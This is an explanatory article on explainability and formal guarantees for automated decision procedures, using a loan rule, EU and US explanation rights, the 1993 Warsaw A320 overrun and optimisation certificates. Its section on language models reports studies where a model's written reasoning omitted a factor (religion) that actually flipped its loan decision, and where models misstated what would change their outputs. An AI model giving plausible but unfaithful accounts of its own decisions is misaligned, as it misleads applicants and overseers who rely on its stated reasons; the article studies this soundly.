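# Explainability and formal guarantees for automated decision procedures

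## What an explanation and a guarantee of a decision are

An automated decision procedure is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns an action, a plan or a ruling. Such programs choose which power stations run tomorrow, what route a delivery van follows and whether an insurer pays a claim. People who build or sell them often say that they are explainable or provably safe. Both terms can have an exact meaning. An explanation is an account of why the procedure returned what it did. A guarantee is a proved statement that the procedure, or one of its answers, meets a written requirement under stated assumptions. Explanations and guarantees require different evidence, and a procedure can have either without the other.

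### Optimisers, planners and language models

An *optimiser*, or solver, works on a problem that somebody has already written as mathematics. The problem has decision variables (such as how much each power station produces in each hour), constraints (such as supply meeting demand) and an objective (such as the lowest total cost). The optimiser searches for the values of the variables that satisfy the constraints and give the best objective value.

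A *planner* starts from a description of the present state, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state to the goal. When actions have uncertain effects, a fixed sequence may fail, so the planner instead computes a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for every state.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It receives the case as text and produces its answer one fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment and picking one. It often writes out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. Any criteria it applies are encoded in billions of numerical weights set during training.

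The optimiser and the planner both depend on an *environment model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world that matters to the decision. Engineers can read it, dispute it and prove things about it. A language model comes with no such description, which accounts for most of the difference in what people can prove about the three.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about a decision procedure states that system S, in environment E, satisfies a *specification* φ. The specification is a precise statement of what the decision must satisfy, written so that a program can check it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual process. A verification program takes the specification, a description of the system and a model of the environment, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the program normally also returns a counterexample,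 which is a run of the system that violates the specification. If the answer is yes, some tools also supply a proof that others can check.

The whole statement is conditional on E and φ. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) states the theorem in conditional form, so that the behaviour satisfies certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. A verified system can therefore still do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirement is wrong. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, for ever, and a proof that it maximises the dirt it collects would be correct.

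So engineers need two kinds of check. *Verification* compares a system or an answer with its specification. *Validation* examines whether the specification and the environment model fit the actual need and the real world. Russell and colleagues put the questions as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Validation always depends on somebody's judgement because, as they point out, "desirable" has no separate formal definition against which to verify the specification itself.

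Claims about solvers and planners often involve three properties. A procedure is *sound* if every answer it returns is correct by the specification, and *complete* if it finds an answer whenever one exists. Neither property is much use alone. A planner that always reports failure is sound because it never returns a wrong plan. A planner that tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on, is complete but may take too long to be useful. An answer is *optimal* if no permitted answer has a better objective value. All three properties are relative to the environment model. The cheapest power schedule, for example, is cheapest only for the demand forecast the solver was given.

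A proof of soundness covers every answer a program will return, and it can be very hard to obtain for a large program. A *certificate* is a record that the program produces along with one answer, which an independent and simpler program can use to confirm the claim made for that answer. The user then has to trust only the checking program. A plan is almost its own certificate, since a short program can apply the actions one by one and check whether they reach the goal. A claim of optimality needs a further record because it concerns all the answers the solver did not return, and some solvers can produce one.

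Testing gives weaker support. A test can expose a failure, but passing tests doesn't rule out failures in untried cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recalls that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. Statistical evidence is stronger because it can estimate how often failures will occur in untried cases. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues say, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. That bound is a little too low. If the rate were exactly one failure per million miles and failures were independent, the car would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the bound has to rise to about three per million. The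 inference also stops being valid when conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars, as the paper suggests.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" broadly, to include a proof for all inputs, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, and an estimate of such a limit that would converge given enough computation. The estimate belongs with statistical evidence, since at any given moment nobody has proved that it is a true upper limit.

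### A loan rule

A hypothetical lender approves a loan exactly when the applicant's monthly income m is at least three times the monthly repayment r, or m ≥ 3r. An applicant with an income of 2,700 asks for a loan with a repayment of 1,000. The lender refuses because the applicant would need an income of at least 3,000. The lender would have approved the application if the applicant had earned 300 more a month or asked for a smaller loan with a repayment of 900.

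The lender wants to promise that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The technical name for this is monotonicity. As *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines it for credit scoring, a function is monotonic in certain inputs if raising them, with all the others fixed, never lowers its output. For the loan rule the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the rule approves income m at repayment r; then m ≥ 3r.
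2. For any higher income m′ we have m′ > m ≥ 3r, so the rule approves m′ too.

In the general form, S is the rule and φ is monotonicity. E contains at least two assumptions that are easy to overlook, namely that the number on the form is the applicant's actual income and that the repayment stays the same. A borrower who earns 3,000 gets a loan with repayments of 1,000 a month. If she then earns 3,300 and asks for a larger loan with repayments of 1,200, the lender refuses her, because the rule now requires an income of 3,600. The theorem still holds because the repayment changed, but a customer who had heard only that earning more can never hurt would reasonably feel misled.

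Validation determines whether φ is the right requirement. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) treats it as an ordinary expectation that a higher salary brings a larger approved loan, all else equal, which seems right for a commercial lender. The same specification would be wrong for public housing in the United States, which admits only households below an income limit, because a higher income should sometimes turn an approval into a refusal. A system proven to be monotonic would therefore break the housing rules.

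### Explaining a procedure and explaining a decision

"We approve when income is at least three times the repayment" explains a procedure, and "We refused you because 2,700 is less than 3,000" explains one of its decisions. With a rule this simple, a single multiplication is enough to get from the first explanation to the second, but with a large solver, a person can have either explanation without the other. An engineer may understand the search algorithm completely and not know why it moved a flight to six in the morning, while a passenger can learn that the cause was a limit on crew hours without having heard of the algorithm.

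Sometimes the decision that needs explaining is a whole course of action. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies language models acting as agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other software. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, could show which kinds of behaviour went with failure across many runs, but they did not reliably locate the constraint that the agent had violated in a particular failed run. Reviews based on the execution logs located it more consistently.

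An explanation should first of all be true of the procedure it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying reasons for the real ones. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. The loan rule is unusual because the inequality is the entire procedure, so quoting it loses nothing.

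A faithful explanation can be useless to its reader. A printout of every weight and multiplication that led a neural network to refuse an application would be complete, but the applicant could do nothing with it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes this point about systems with millions of interconnected variables. An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. If a clerk wrongly tells the applicant that she was refused because of her short employment record, she will understand at once, but may spend a year acting on false information.

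Most people who ask why have a particular alternative in mind. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research in which explanations always answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the *foil*, is what the person had expected. A *contrastive explanation* answers that question, and the answer depends on the foil. If our applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer is the missing 300. If she asks why it refused her and approved her brother, who also earns 2,700, the answer is that he asked for a loan with a repayment of 800. Such answers are generally easier to give than a complete account of the causes, because they need only the difference between two cases.

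A *counterfactual explanation*, as Wachter and colleagues define it, states the values that certain variables had and other values that would have led to a different output, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they think offering several different changes may help more than offering only the smallest, since people cannot change everything about themselves. The applicant may be unable to earn 300 more but able to borrow less. Anyone who can rerun the procedure can check a counterfactual without access to the procedure's inner workings.

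The loan example has only one rule. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with less than twelve months in their present job, and the applicant has six. "Your income is below three times the repayment" is still a true reason for the refusal, but "With 300 more we would have approved you" is now false. The first explanation lacks what *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) calls *recourse validity*. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, with the request unchanged, can reverse the decision. When several sets of facts would each justify refusal on their own, an explanation must cite at least one fact from every set to have this property.

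Arunkumar V computed how often this matters in seven real rule systems from computer access control and American benefit programmes. In six of them, no single correct reason was enough for at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons. The exception was a policy whose reasons all shared one fact. The percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how many actual applicants face the problem. They do show that a reason can be true without being useful, even when the decision procedure is a short list of rules.

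### The same refusal from a language model

If the lender replaces the program with a language model and gives it the written policy and the application, the model might answer that the application is refused because income is below three times the repayment. The old program's operator would have written the same thing, but we can conclude much less from it when it comes from the model.

The lender can check that 2,700 is less than 3,000, so the refusal agrees with the policy. If the policy is the specification, this one ruling has passed verification. That check is useful, but it does not establish that the stated reason produced the refusal. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show a pair of loan applications that differ by one sentence about religion. The language model's decision flipped between them, though its written reasoning discussed only the finances.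 The average effect was small, 3.7 percentage points. But in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) found that supplying a fact which a small language model had called missing sometimes changed its choice. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers measure faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions.

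The counterfactual is also harder to obtain from a language model than from the rule, where "300 more" comes from a subtraction. One could ask the language model what would have changed its result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven language models, on prediction tasks small enough that the researchers could run every possible input and find the true smallest change. When not asked for the smallest change, the language models mostly proposed changes that worked but were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to say what would have made it predict a high price for a house, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data. When asked for the smallest change, the language models mostly proposed changes that were too small, and on the income task the average share that reversed the prediction fell from 97%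 to 36%. Newer language models may do better, though Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a language model's general ability and its success at this.

The lender could skip the question and run the language model again with an income of 3,000. That is a fair test of one counterfactual, but it cannot prove the theorem. Under the rule, an approval at 3,000 guarantees approval at every higher income. An approval from the language model applies only to an income of 3,000 in that wording, and possibly only to that run, since many systems pick each fragment of text partly at random. Even writing the specification down is hard. The input is text, and the same income may appear in it as a monthly figure, a weekly wage or a remark in a covering letter, so income is no longer a variable that one can raise while holding the rest fixed.

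### Explained, proved and unjust

The original loan rule may be a bad one even though it has a complete explanation and a proof. The refused applicant may have paid 1,100 a month in rent for ten years without missing a payment. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be correct. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, here whether she would repay. It is *epistemically correct* if it matches what her true features warrant (such as her real income, even if the lender's records differ), given the risk the lender has chosen to accept. "300 more" is advice for someone who accepts the refusal and wants a different result next time, but it doesn't help someone who says the refusal was a mistake. The paper argues that she would have better grounds for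 contesting it if her data contained an error, if the lender neglected evidence, or if equally well-supported prediction systems disagreed about her case. These grounds still assume the lender's own standards, which she could also contest.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) correctly notes that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee", because it restricts the direction in which each factor pushes the score but doesn't constrain error rates across groups. If one group earns less than another and asks for similar loans, the loan rule will refuse members of the lower-earning group more often, including many who would have repaid, even though the two-line proof still holds. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* therefore goes too far when it says that monotonic constraints ensure fairness in credit scoring.

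A decision can also have a guarantee without an explanation. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove monotonicity for neural networks built from linear pieces. They turn the question into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle, and train the network under a growing penalty for violations until the proof succeeds. *Counterexample-Guided Learning* instead corrects a finished network's predictions as it makes them, so that the corrected output is provably monotonic. A lender with such a network could promise that, all else equal, no applicant scores lower for earning more, and still be unable to tell a refused applicant why they were refused. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), such proofs are so hard for networks built from smooth curves that existing checkers either handle only linear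 pieces or give up completeness. All of these networks take a fixed list of numbers as input, unlike a language model reading an application letter.

Readability does not prove that rules satisfy a property such as monotonicity. A lender's rules might fit on one page that anybody could read, yet mistakenly refuse incomes between 4,000 and 4,100. An applicant on 4,050 would then be a counterexample to monotonicity. An opaque system can also make good decisions with neither an explanation nor a proof. The lender might see from its records that nearly all borrowers repay, but those records would not cover the people it turned away.

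## Stating what must be explained and what must be proved

Before explaining a decision or proving something about it, someone has to settle what the explanation must answer and what the proof must establish. Both depend on who will use them. A refused loan applicant needs to know whether to correct an error, change something about her circumstances or dispute the decision. A guarantee about the lender's program does little for her, because monotonicity can hold for every applicant even when the lender has her income wrong. The lender's staff need explanations that help them find faults, and these may be far too technical for the applicant. A guarantee can also spare staff from reviewing every answer by hand. A regulator is concerned with the decisions as a whole. It can often demand data and code that the applicant will never see, so it can check claims that she has to take on trust.

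### What the law entitles a refused customer to know

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to a solely automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union established much of what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but its explanation didn't fit the refusal, because the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing.

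The agency came under the rule even though it only supplied the score and the phone company made the refusal. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, and a second court, which had to enforce that ruling, needed to know what the agency should hand over. The second court's expert proposed disclosing the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the agency had computed by the same rule in the six months before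 and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that lets her understand which of her data the agency used and how. The agency must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions. An expert might be able to recompute CK's score from a formula, but the formula would not help her see what to dispute.

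The Court added that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual, which would tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. It did not rule that counterfactuals always suffice, and there are cases where they may not. CK could be told, truthfully, that she would have passed with 300 more a month, even though a different address would also have changed the result and she might want to contest the use of her address.

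The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The Court said that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the one it showed her, the agency must explain the difference. But the Court did not give her everything the expert thought she needed to check the answer. A company that objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that EU law precludes Austria's general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. An authority with the formula and the data could test whether an explanation is faithful, even where the customer cannot.

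The EU's AI Act adds a right that extends to decisions people make with a system's help. Article 86 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*) lets an affected person demand that the organisation using the system provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring of individuals, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

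Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changes neither the article nor that date. However, it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, according to its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Since Article 86 depends on that classification, a refused borrower probably can't make much use of it before then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk regime only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A literal reading could leave a private lender's old, unchanged system outside Article 86 indefinitely.

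In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a program decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Because the duty is in the statute, a regulator can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and rules out answers such as "you did not reach the qualifying score". Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant can then object if the lender has her address history wrong, but she doesn't learn how long a residence would have satisfied the lender. American law therefore requires something closer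 to a list of causes, whereas the European judgment allows for advice about what would have changed the result.

### From a requirement to a specification

None of these duties requires a proof. Anyone who wants a proof has to turn the duty into a specification, which means deciding what each word refers to.

Suppose the lender's manager says that everyone who applies should get an answer. An engineer first has to choose which event in the computer's records counts as a request and which counts as an answer. If any outgoing email counts as an answer, an automatic acknowledgement satisfies the requirement. A first version in symbols might be □(request → ◇answer), where □ means "at all times", → means "if … then" and ◇ means "now or at some later time".

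Under this version, a single answer counts for every earlier request, so the lender could reply to one applicant in fifty and still comply. It also sets no deadline, so no finite record can show a breach, because the answer might still be on its way. A better version requires a separate answer to each request i within 30 days: for every i, □(requestᵢ → ◇≤30 answerᵢ). The manager may well have meant this, but the original sentence did not make it clear.

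Other requirements need other forms. Here are four common ones for the same lender:

| Form | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The loans approved in a day never total more than the day's budget | Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ ≤ B |
| Optimality claim | No other choice within the budget has a higher expected profit | v(x) ≤ v(x*) for every x in F |
| Probability bound | The lender refuses at most 1% of the applicants who would repay | P(refusal ∣ would repay) ≤ 0.01 |
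| Rule over time | The lender eventually answers every request | for every i, □(requestᵢ → ◇answerᵢ) |

Here aᵢ is the amount of loan i, xᵢ is 1 if the lender approves it and 0 if not, and B is the budget. F contains every choice of approvals that fits the budget, x* is the choice the program returned, and v gives the expected profit.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 and three people ask for loans of 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000, with expected profits of 500, 450 and 300. Approving the 5,000 and 4,000 loans satisfies the hard constraint and earns 750. Approving the 6,000 and 4,000 loans also satisfies it and earns 800. Approving the 6,000 and 5,000 loans would earn 950 but exceed the budget. The optimal profit is therefore 800, and a program that approved the 5,000 and 4,000 loans would satisfy the hard constraint but not the optimality claim.

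Probability bounds are easy to misread. A guarantee that a lender refuses at most 1% of applicants who would repay does not mean that at most 1% of its refusals are mistakes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender refuses nine of them and eleven of the other hundred. It meets the bound, since nine is 1% of 900, but nine of its twenty refusals, or 45%, are mistakes. The bound is also an average over applicants, so all nine mistakes could come from one village with only thirty applicants who would repay.

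### How specifications go wrong

The simplest fault is a missing condition. An optimiser might schedule a power station to produce 100 megawatts at seven o'clock and 400 at eight because nobody specified that the station can raise its output by only 100 megawatts an hour. Such an omission is usually noticed quickly. Respecting a limit usually costs money, so a search for the cheapest schedule tends to return one that breaks the missing limit.

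Another fault comes from proxies, measurable things that stand in for what people care about. The lender in the table can't observe whether somebody it refused would have repaid, so it must test its probability bound against a substitute, such as the record of similar borrowers it accepted. In CK's case, the expert's examples of the personal data behind a score were date of birth, address and sex, none of which measures whether a person can pay 10 euros a month. A proof that the agency had computed her score correctly would not have shown whether she could pay.

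A specification can also hold only because its condition never occurs. Suppose the lender wants a person to review every application with a default risk above 20%. The engineer writes □(risk > 20 → ◇review), but the program stores risk as a number between 0 and 1, so the condition is never true. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the proof succeeds even if nobody reviews any applications. Such a specification is *vacuous*. The engineer can detect the problem by trying to prove that risk never exceeds 20. If that proof also succeeds, the original specification is vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample gives the engineer a case to inspect in which the condition does occur.

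### The landing at Warsaw

All three faults help explain an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in heavy rain, left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the braking logic and reconstructs the landing second by second.

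The aircraft had wheel brakes, reversers that turn the engines' thrust against the direction of travel, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift. Reversers and fully raised ground spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft released them only when its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. Let C_L and C_R mean that the left and right shock absorbers are compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, and let W_L and W_R be the wheel speeds in knots on the two sides. Once the crew had selected the devices, the conditions for releasing them, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", were:

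- ground spoilers: (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (W_L > 72 ∧ W_R > 72)
- reversers: C_L ∧ C_R

The control tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. But the wind had shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, while the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The recorders did not show the left wheels on the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

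In those nine seconds the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and called for help from the captain beside him. The crew also set the reversers to full, but neither the reversers nor the spoilers deployed. Once the left shock absorber compressed, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully and the reversers took five to reach full power. The wheel brakes started working after about four seconds. In its account of the landing, the Main Commission attributes the wheel brakes' delay to the 72-knot threshold, but its own description of the system rules that out. Water on the runway and worn tyres then weakened the braking.

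The Main Commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. It had used 755 metres between the first touch and the compression of the left shock absorber, while slowing only from 170 to 154 knots. These figures suggest that the delay mattered, though they don't show exactly where an earlier release would have stopped the aircraft.

Even so, the Main Commission named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause. The crew had not reacted to the tailwind shown on their instruments, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the operations manual lacked information on how much extra runway a faster landing needs.

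The release logic for the spoilers and reversers behaved as specified throughout. An engineer could have proved □(reversers deployed → aircraft on the ground), and it would have held during the landing. The missing requirement was that the reversers deploy within, say, two seconds if the aircraft is on the ground and the crew has selected them. The logic used compressed shock absorbers as a proxy for being on the ground, but in a fast, banked landing the aircraft was on the ground before both were compressed. The statement "if both shock absorbers are compressed and the crew has selected the reversers, they deploy" was vacuously true for nine seconds, while the aircraft covered more than a quarter of the runway.

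A better condition is not obvious. If one compressed shock absorber were enough, the reversers would have deployed sooner at Warsaw, but they might also deploy when an aircraft touches down on one side and bounces back into the air. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would let the pilots decide. At Warsaw, however, the crew wrongly believed that both sides were firmly on the runway.

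### Questions to ask before attempting a proof

Whether an engineer or a language model drafts the specification, the people who will rely on it should ask questions about it before anyone spends months on a proof.

1. Could a useless procedure satisfy it? A lender that refuses everybody stays within its budget, and its decisions are monotonic in income. Both requirements need another one beside them about whom the lender must approve.
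2. Can every condition come true? Somebody should produce at least one realistic case for each "if".
3. What must happen when a condition is false? The answer may be "nothing", but then a person should have chosen it. On the A320, it meant that the crew had no way to override the lock.
4. Which measurement stands for each word, and when do the two come apart? The people who do the work are the ones to ask. Pilots know that a crosswind landing often puts one side down first.
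5. Would we accept every outcome that it permits? Engineers can have a solver generate extreme permitted answers and show them to the people who asked for the system. A jump from 100 to 400 megawatts is easier to spot in a schedule than as a missing line among hundreds of constraints.
6. Over which cases does each probability run, and who bears the errors? A bound for all applicants promises nothing to a particular village.
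7. What record would reveal a breach, and who would see it? If the answer is nobody, the specification needs a deadline, a log or a different measurement.

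## Having an optimiser prove its answer

Anyone can check that an optimiser's answer satisfies the constraints by substituting the numbers. Checking that no permitted answer is better is harder. For the lender with three loans, we could list and compare every selection, but a schedule for a few hundred power stations has too many possibilities to list, and infinitely many if outputs can vary continuously. Even so, for a large class of problems, a few multiplications are enough to check that an answer is optimal.

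### Two power plants and a three-line proof

Plant A can supply up to 100 megawatts (MW) at 20 euros per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 100 MW at 50 euros. Demand for the coming hour is 150 MW. The decision variables are the two outputs, a and b, in megawatts:

- objective: minimise the hourly cost, 20a + 50b
- demand: a + b ≥ 150
- capacity: a ≤ 100 and b ≤ 100
- neither output is negative: a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

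This is a *linear program*, because the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add them up. The best answer uses the cheap plant fully and takes the rest from the other, so A supplies 100 and B supplies 50. The cost is 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 4,500 euros an hour. Here is a proof that no schedule costs less:

1. Multiply the demand constraint by 50, which gives 50a + 50b ≥ 7,500.
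2. Multiply A's capacity limit by 30, which gives 30a ≤ 3,000.
3. Subtract the capacity line from the demand line, which gives 20a + 50b ≥ 4,500.

The left side of the last line is the cost, so every schedule that meets demand and stays within A's limit costs at least 4,500. The operator has a schedule that costs exactly that. The proof holds however the schedule and the numbers 50 and 30 were found, so those two numbers are a certificate of optimality.

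They come from a second optimisation problem, the *dual*. Its variables are the prices p per megawatt of demand, s per megawatt of A's capacity and t per megawatt of B's.

- objective: maximise 150p − 100s − 100t
- plant A: p − s ≤ 20
- plant B: p − t ≤ 50
- no price is negative

For any feasible schedule and any prices that satisfy these constraints, the cost 20a + 50b is at least (p − s)a + (p − t)b, because the dual constraints keep each bracket at or below that plant's unit cost. This sum equals p(a + b) − sa − tb, which is at least 150p − 100s − 100t because a + b is at least 150 and neither output exceeds 100. Every permitted set of prices therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every feasible schedule. This is *weak duality*. With no price on B's capacity, prices of 40 on demand and 20 on A's capacity give a bound of 4,000, which is valid but too low to prove optimality. Raising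 them to 50 and 30 gives 150 × 50 − 100 × 30 = 4,500. *Strong duality* is the theorem that whenever a linear program has an optimum, some set of prices gives a bound exactly equal to its value, so every optimum of a linear program has a proof like this one.

The prices also measure how much one more megawatt of demand or capacity would change the cost. Demand has a price of 50 because one more megawatt would have to come from B, raising the hour's cost to 4,550. A's capacity has a price of 30 because one more megawatt there would replace power at 50 with power at 20. B has capacity to spare, so adding more would save nothing. These prices hold only over a range. If demand were below 100, A could supply all of it, and a further megawatt would cost 20.

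Multipliers can also prove that no answer exists. If demand is 250, subtracting both capacity limits from a + b ≥ 250 leaves 0 ≥ 50, which is false, so no schedule can meet that demand. Such a proof is called a *Farkas certificate*.

The same check works on much larger problems. *Linear programming certificates for dimension bounds of hyperbolic Coxeter polytopes* (2026) used linear programs with thousands of variables and rows to prove a result in geometry. An ordinary numerical solver found the multipliers. The exact check converted them to fractions and tested them against every row, so the proof did not rely on the solver's arithmetic.

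### Branch and bound

A linear program can set a plant's output to a fractional value such as 37.5 MW, but whether to run the plant or approve a loan is a yes-or-no decision, which calls for whole-number variables. With such variables, a single set of prices usually no longer proves the optimum, so solvers typically split the problem into cases, a method called *branch and bound*.

The lender has a budget of 10,000 and three possible loans of 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000, with expected profits of 500, 450 and 300. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, as if the lender could approve part of a loan. This easier problem, the *relaxation*, is a linear program. Its best profit can't be lower than the best profit from whole loans, because every selection of whole loans is still allowed. Here it approves all of the 5,000 loan and five-sixths of the 6,000 loan, for a profit of about 866.67,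 so no selection of whole loans can earn more than that.

Approving five-sixths of a loan is not an option, so the solver creates two cases, one with the 6,000 loan refused and one with it approved, and solves the relaxation in each.

| Case | Best profit in the relaxation | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decided | 866.67 | Splits on the 6,000 loan |
| 6,000 refused | 750 | Keeps this answer (5,000 and 4,000 approved) as the best so far |
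| 6,000 approved | 860 | Splits on the 5,000 loan, since the relaxation approves four-fifths of it |
| 6,000 approved, 5,000 refused | 800 | Replaces the best answer so far (6,000 and 4,000 approved) |
| 6,000 and 5,000 approved | none | Discards the case, which exceeds the budget |

No case remains open, so 800 is the optimum. On larger problems, the solver avoids most of the work by dropping cases without splitting them. It drops a case when the best value of the case's relaxation is no higher than the best answer so far, because nothing in that case can improve on that answer.

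Suppose the lender stops the run after the third row. It has a selection that earns 750, and the only open case has a bound of 860, so no selection earns more than 860. The difference of 110 is the *gap*. It is 12.8% of the bound, though solvers differ in what they divide by. The lender knows that its selection fits the budget and that finishing the run would add at most 110. It can't conclude that a better selection exists. In this example one does, but it earns only 50 more. In a minimisation problem such as dispatch, the best schedule so far gives an upper limit on the lowest cost, and the relaxations give a lower limit. If the run stops before it finds any whole-number answer, the operator has a bound but no schedule to use.

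The gap limits the loss in profit, but not how much the decisions can differ from those of a finished run. Here the unfinished run refuses the applicant who wants 6,000 and approves the one who wants 5,000, while the finished run does the opposite. That difference would matter far more to both applicants than the 50 in profit at stake for the lender.

Even a run that reports success may have stopped with a gap. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) counted a nonlinear test problem as solved once the relative gap fell to one part in ten thousand. For an hour that costs 4,500 euros, that gap is a harmless 45 cents, but on an annual fuel bill of a billion euros it would be 100,000 euros.

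### Why a solver's report is not yet a proof

All this assumes that the solver computed its bounds correctly. Nearly all solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about sixteen significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. To allow for these errors, solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a small tolerance, which can affect the result.

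Suppose a solver treats any value within a millionth of a whole number as whole. An engineer has written the on/off rule for plant B as b ≤ 10,000,000 × z, where b is the plant's output in MW and z is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. The engineer chose the huge number for convenience, to mean "no limit when on". The solver can then set z to 0.000001, which passes as "off", while plant B delivers 10 MW and the schedule omits its start-up cost.

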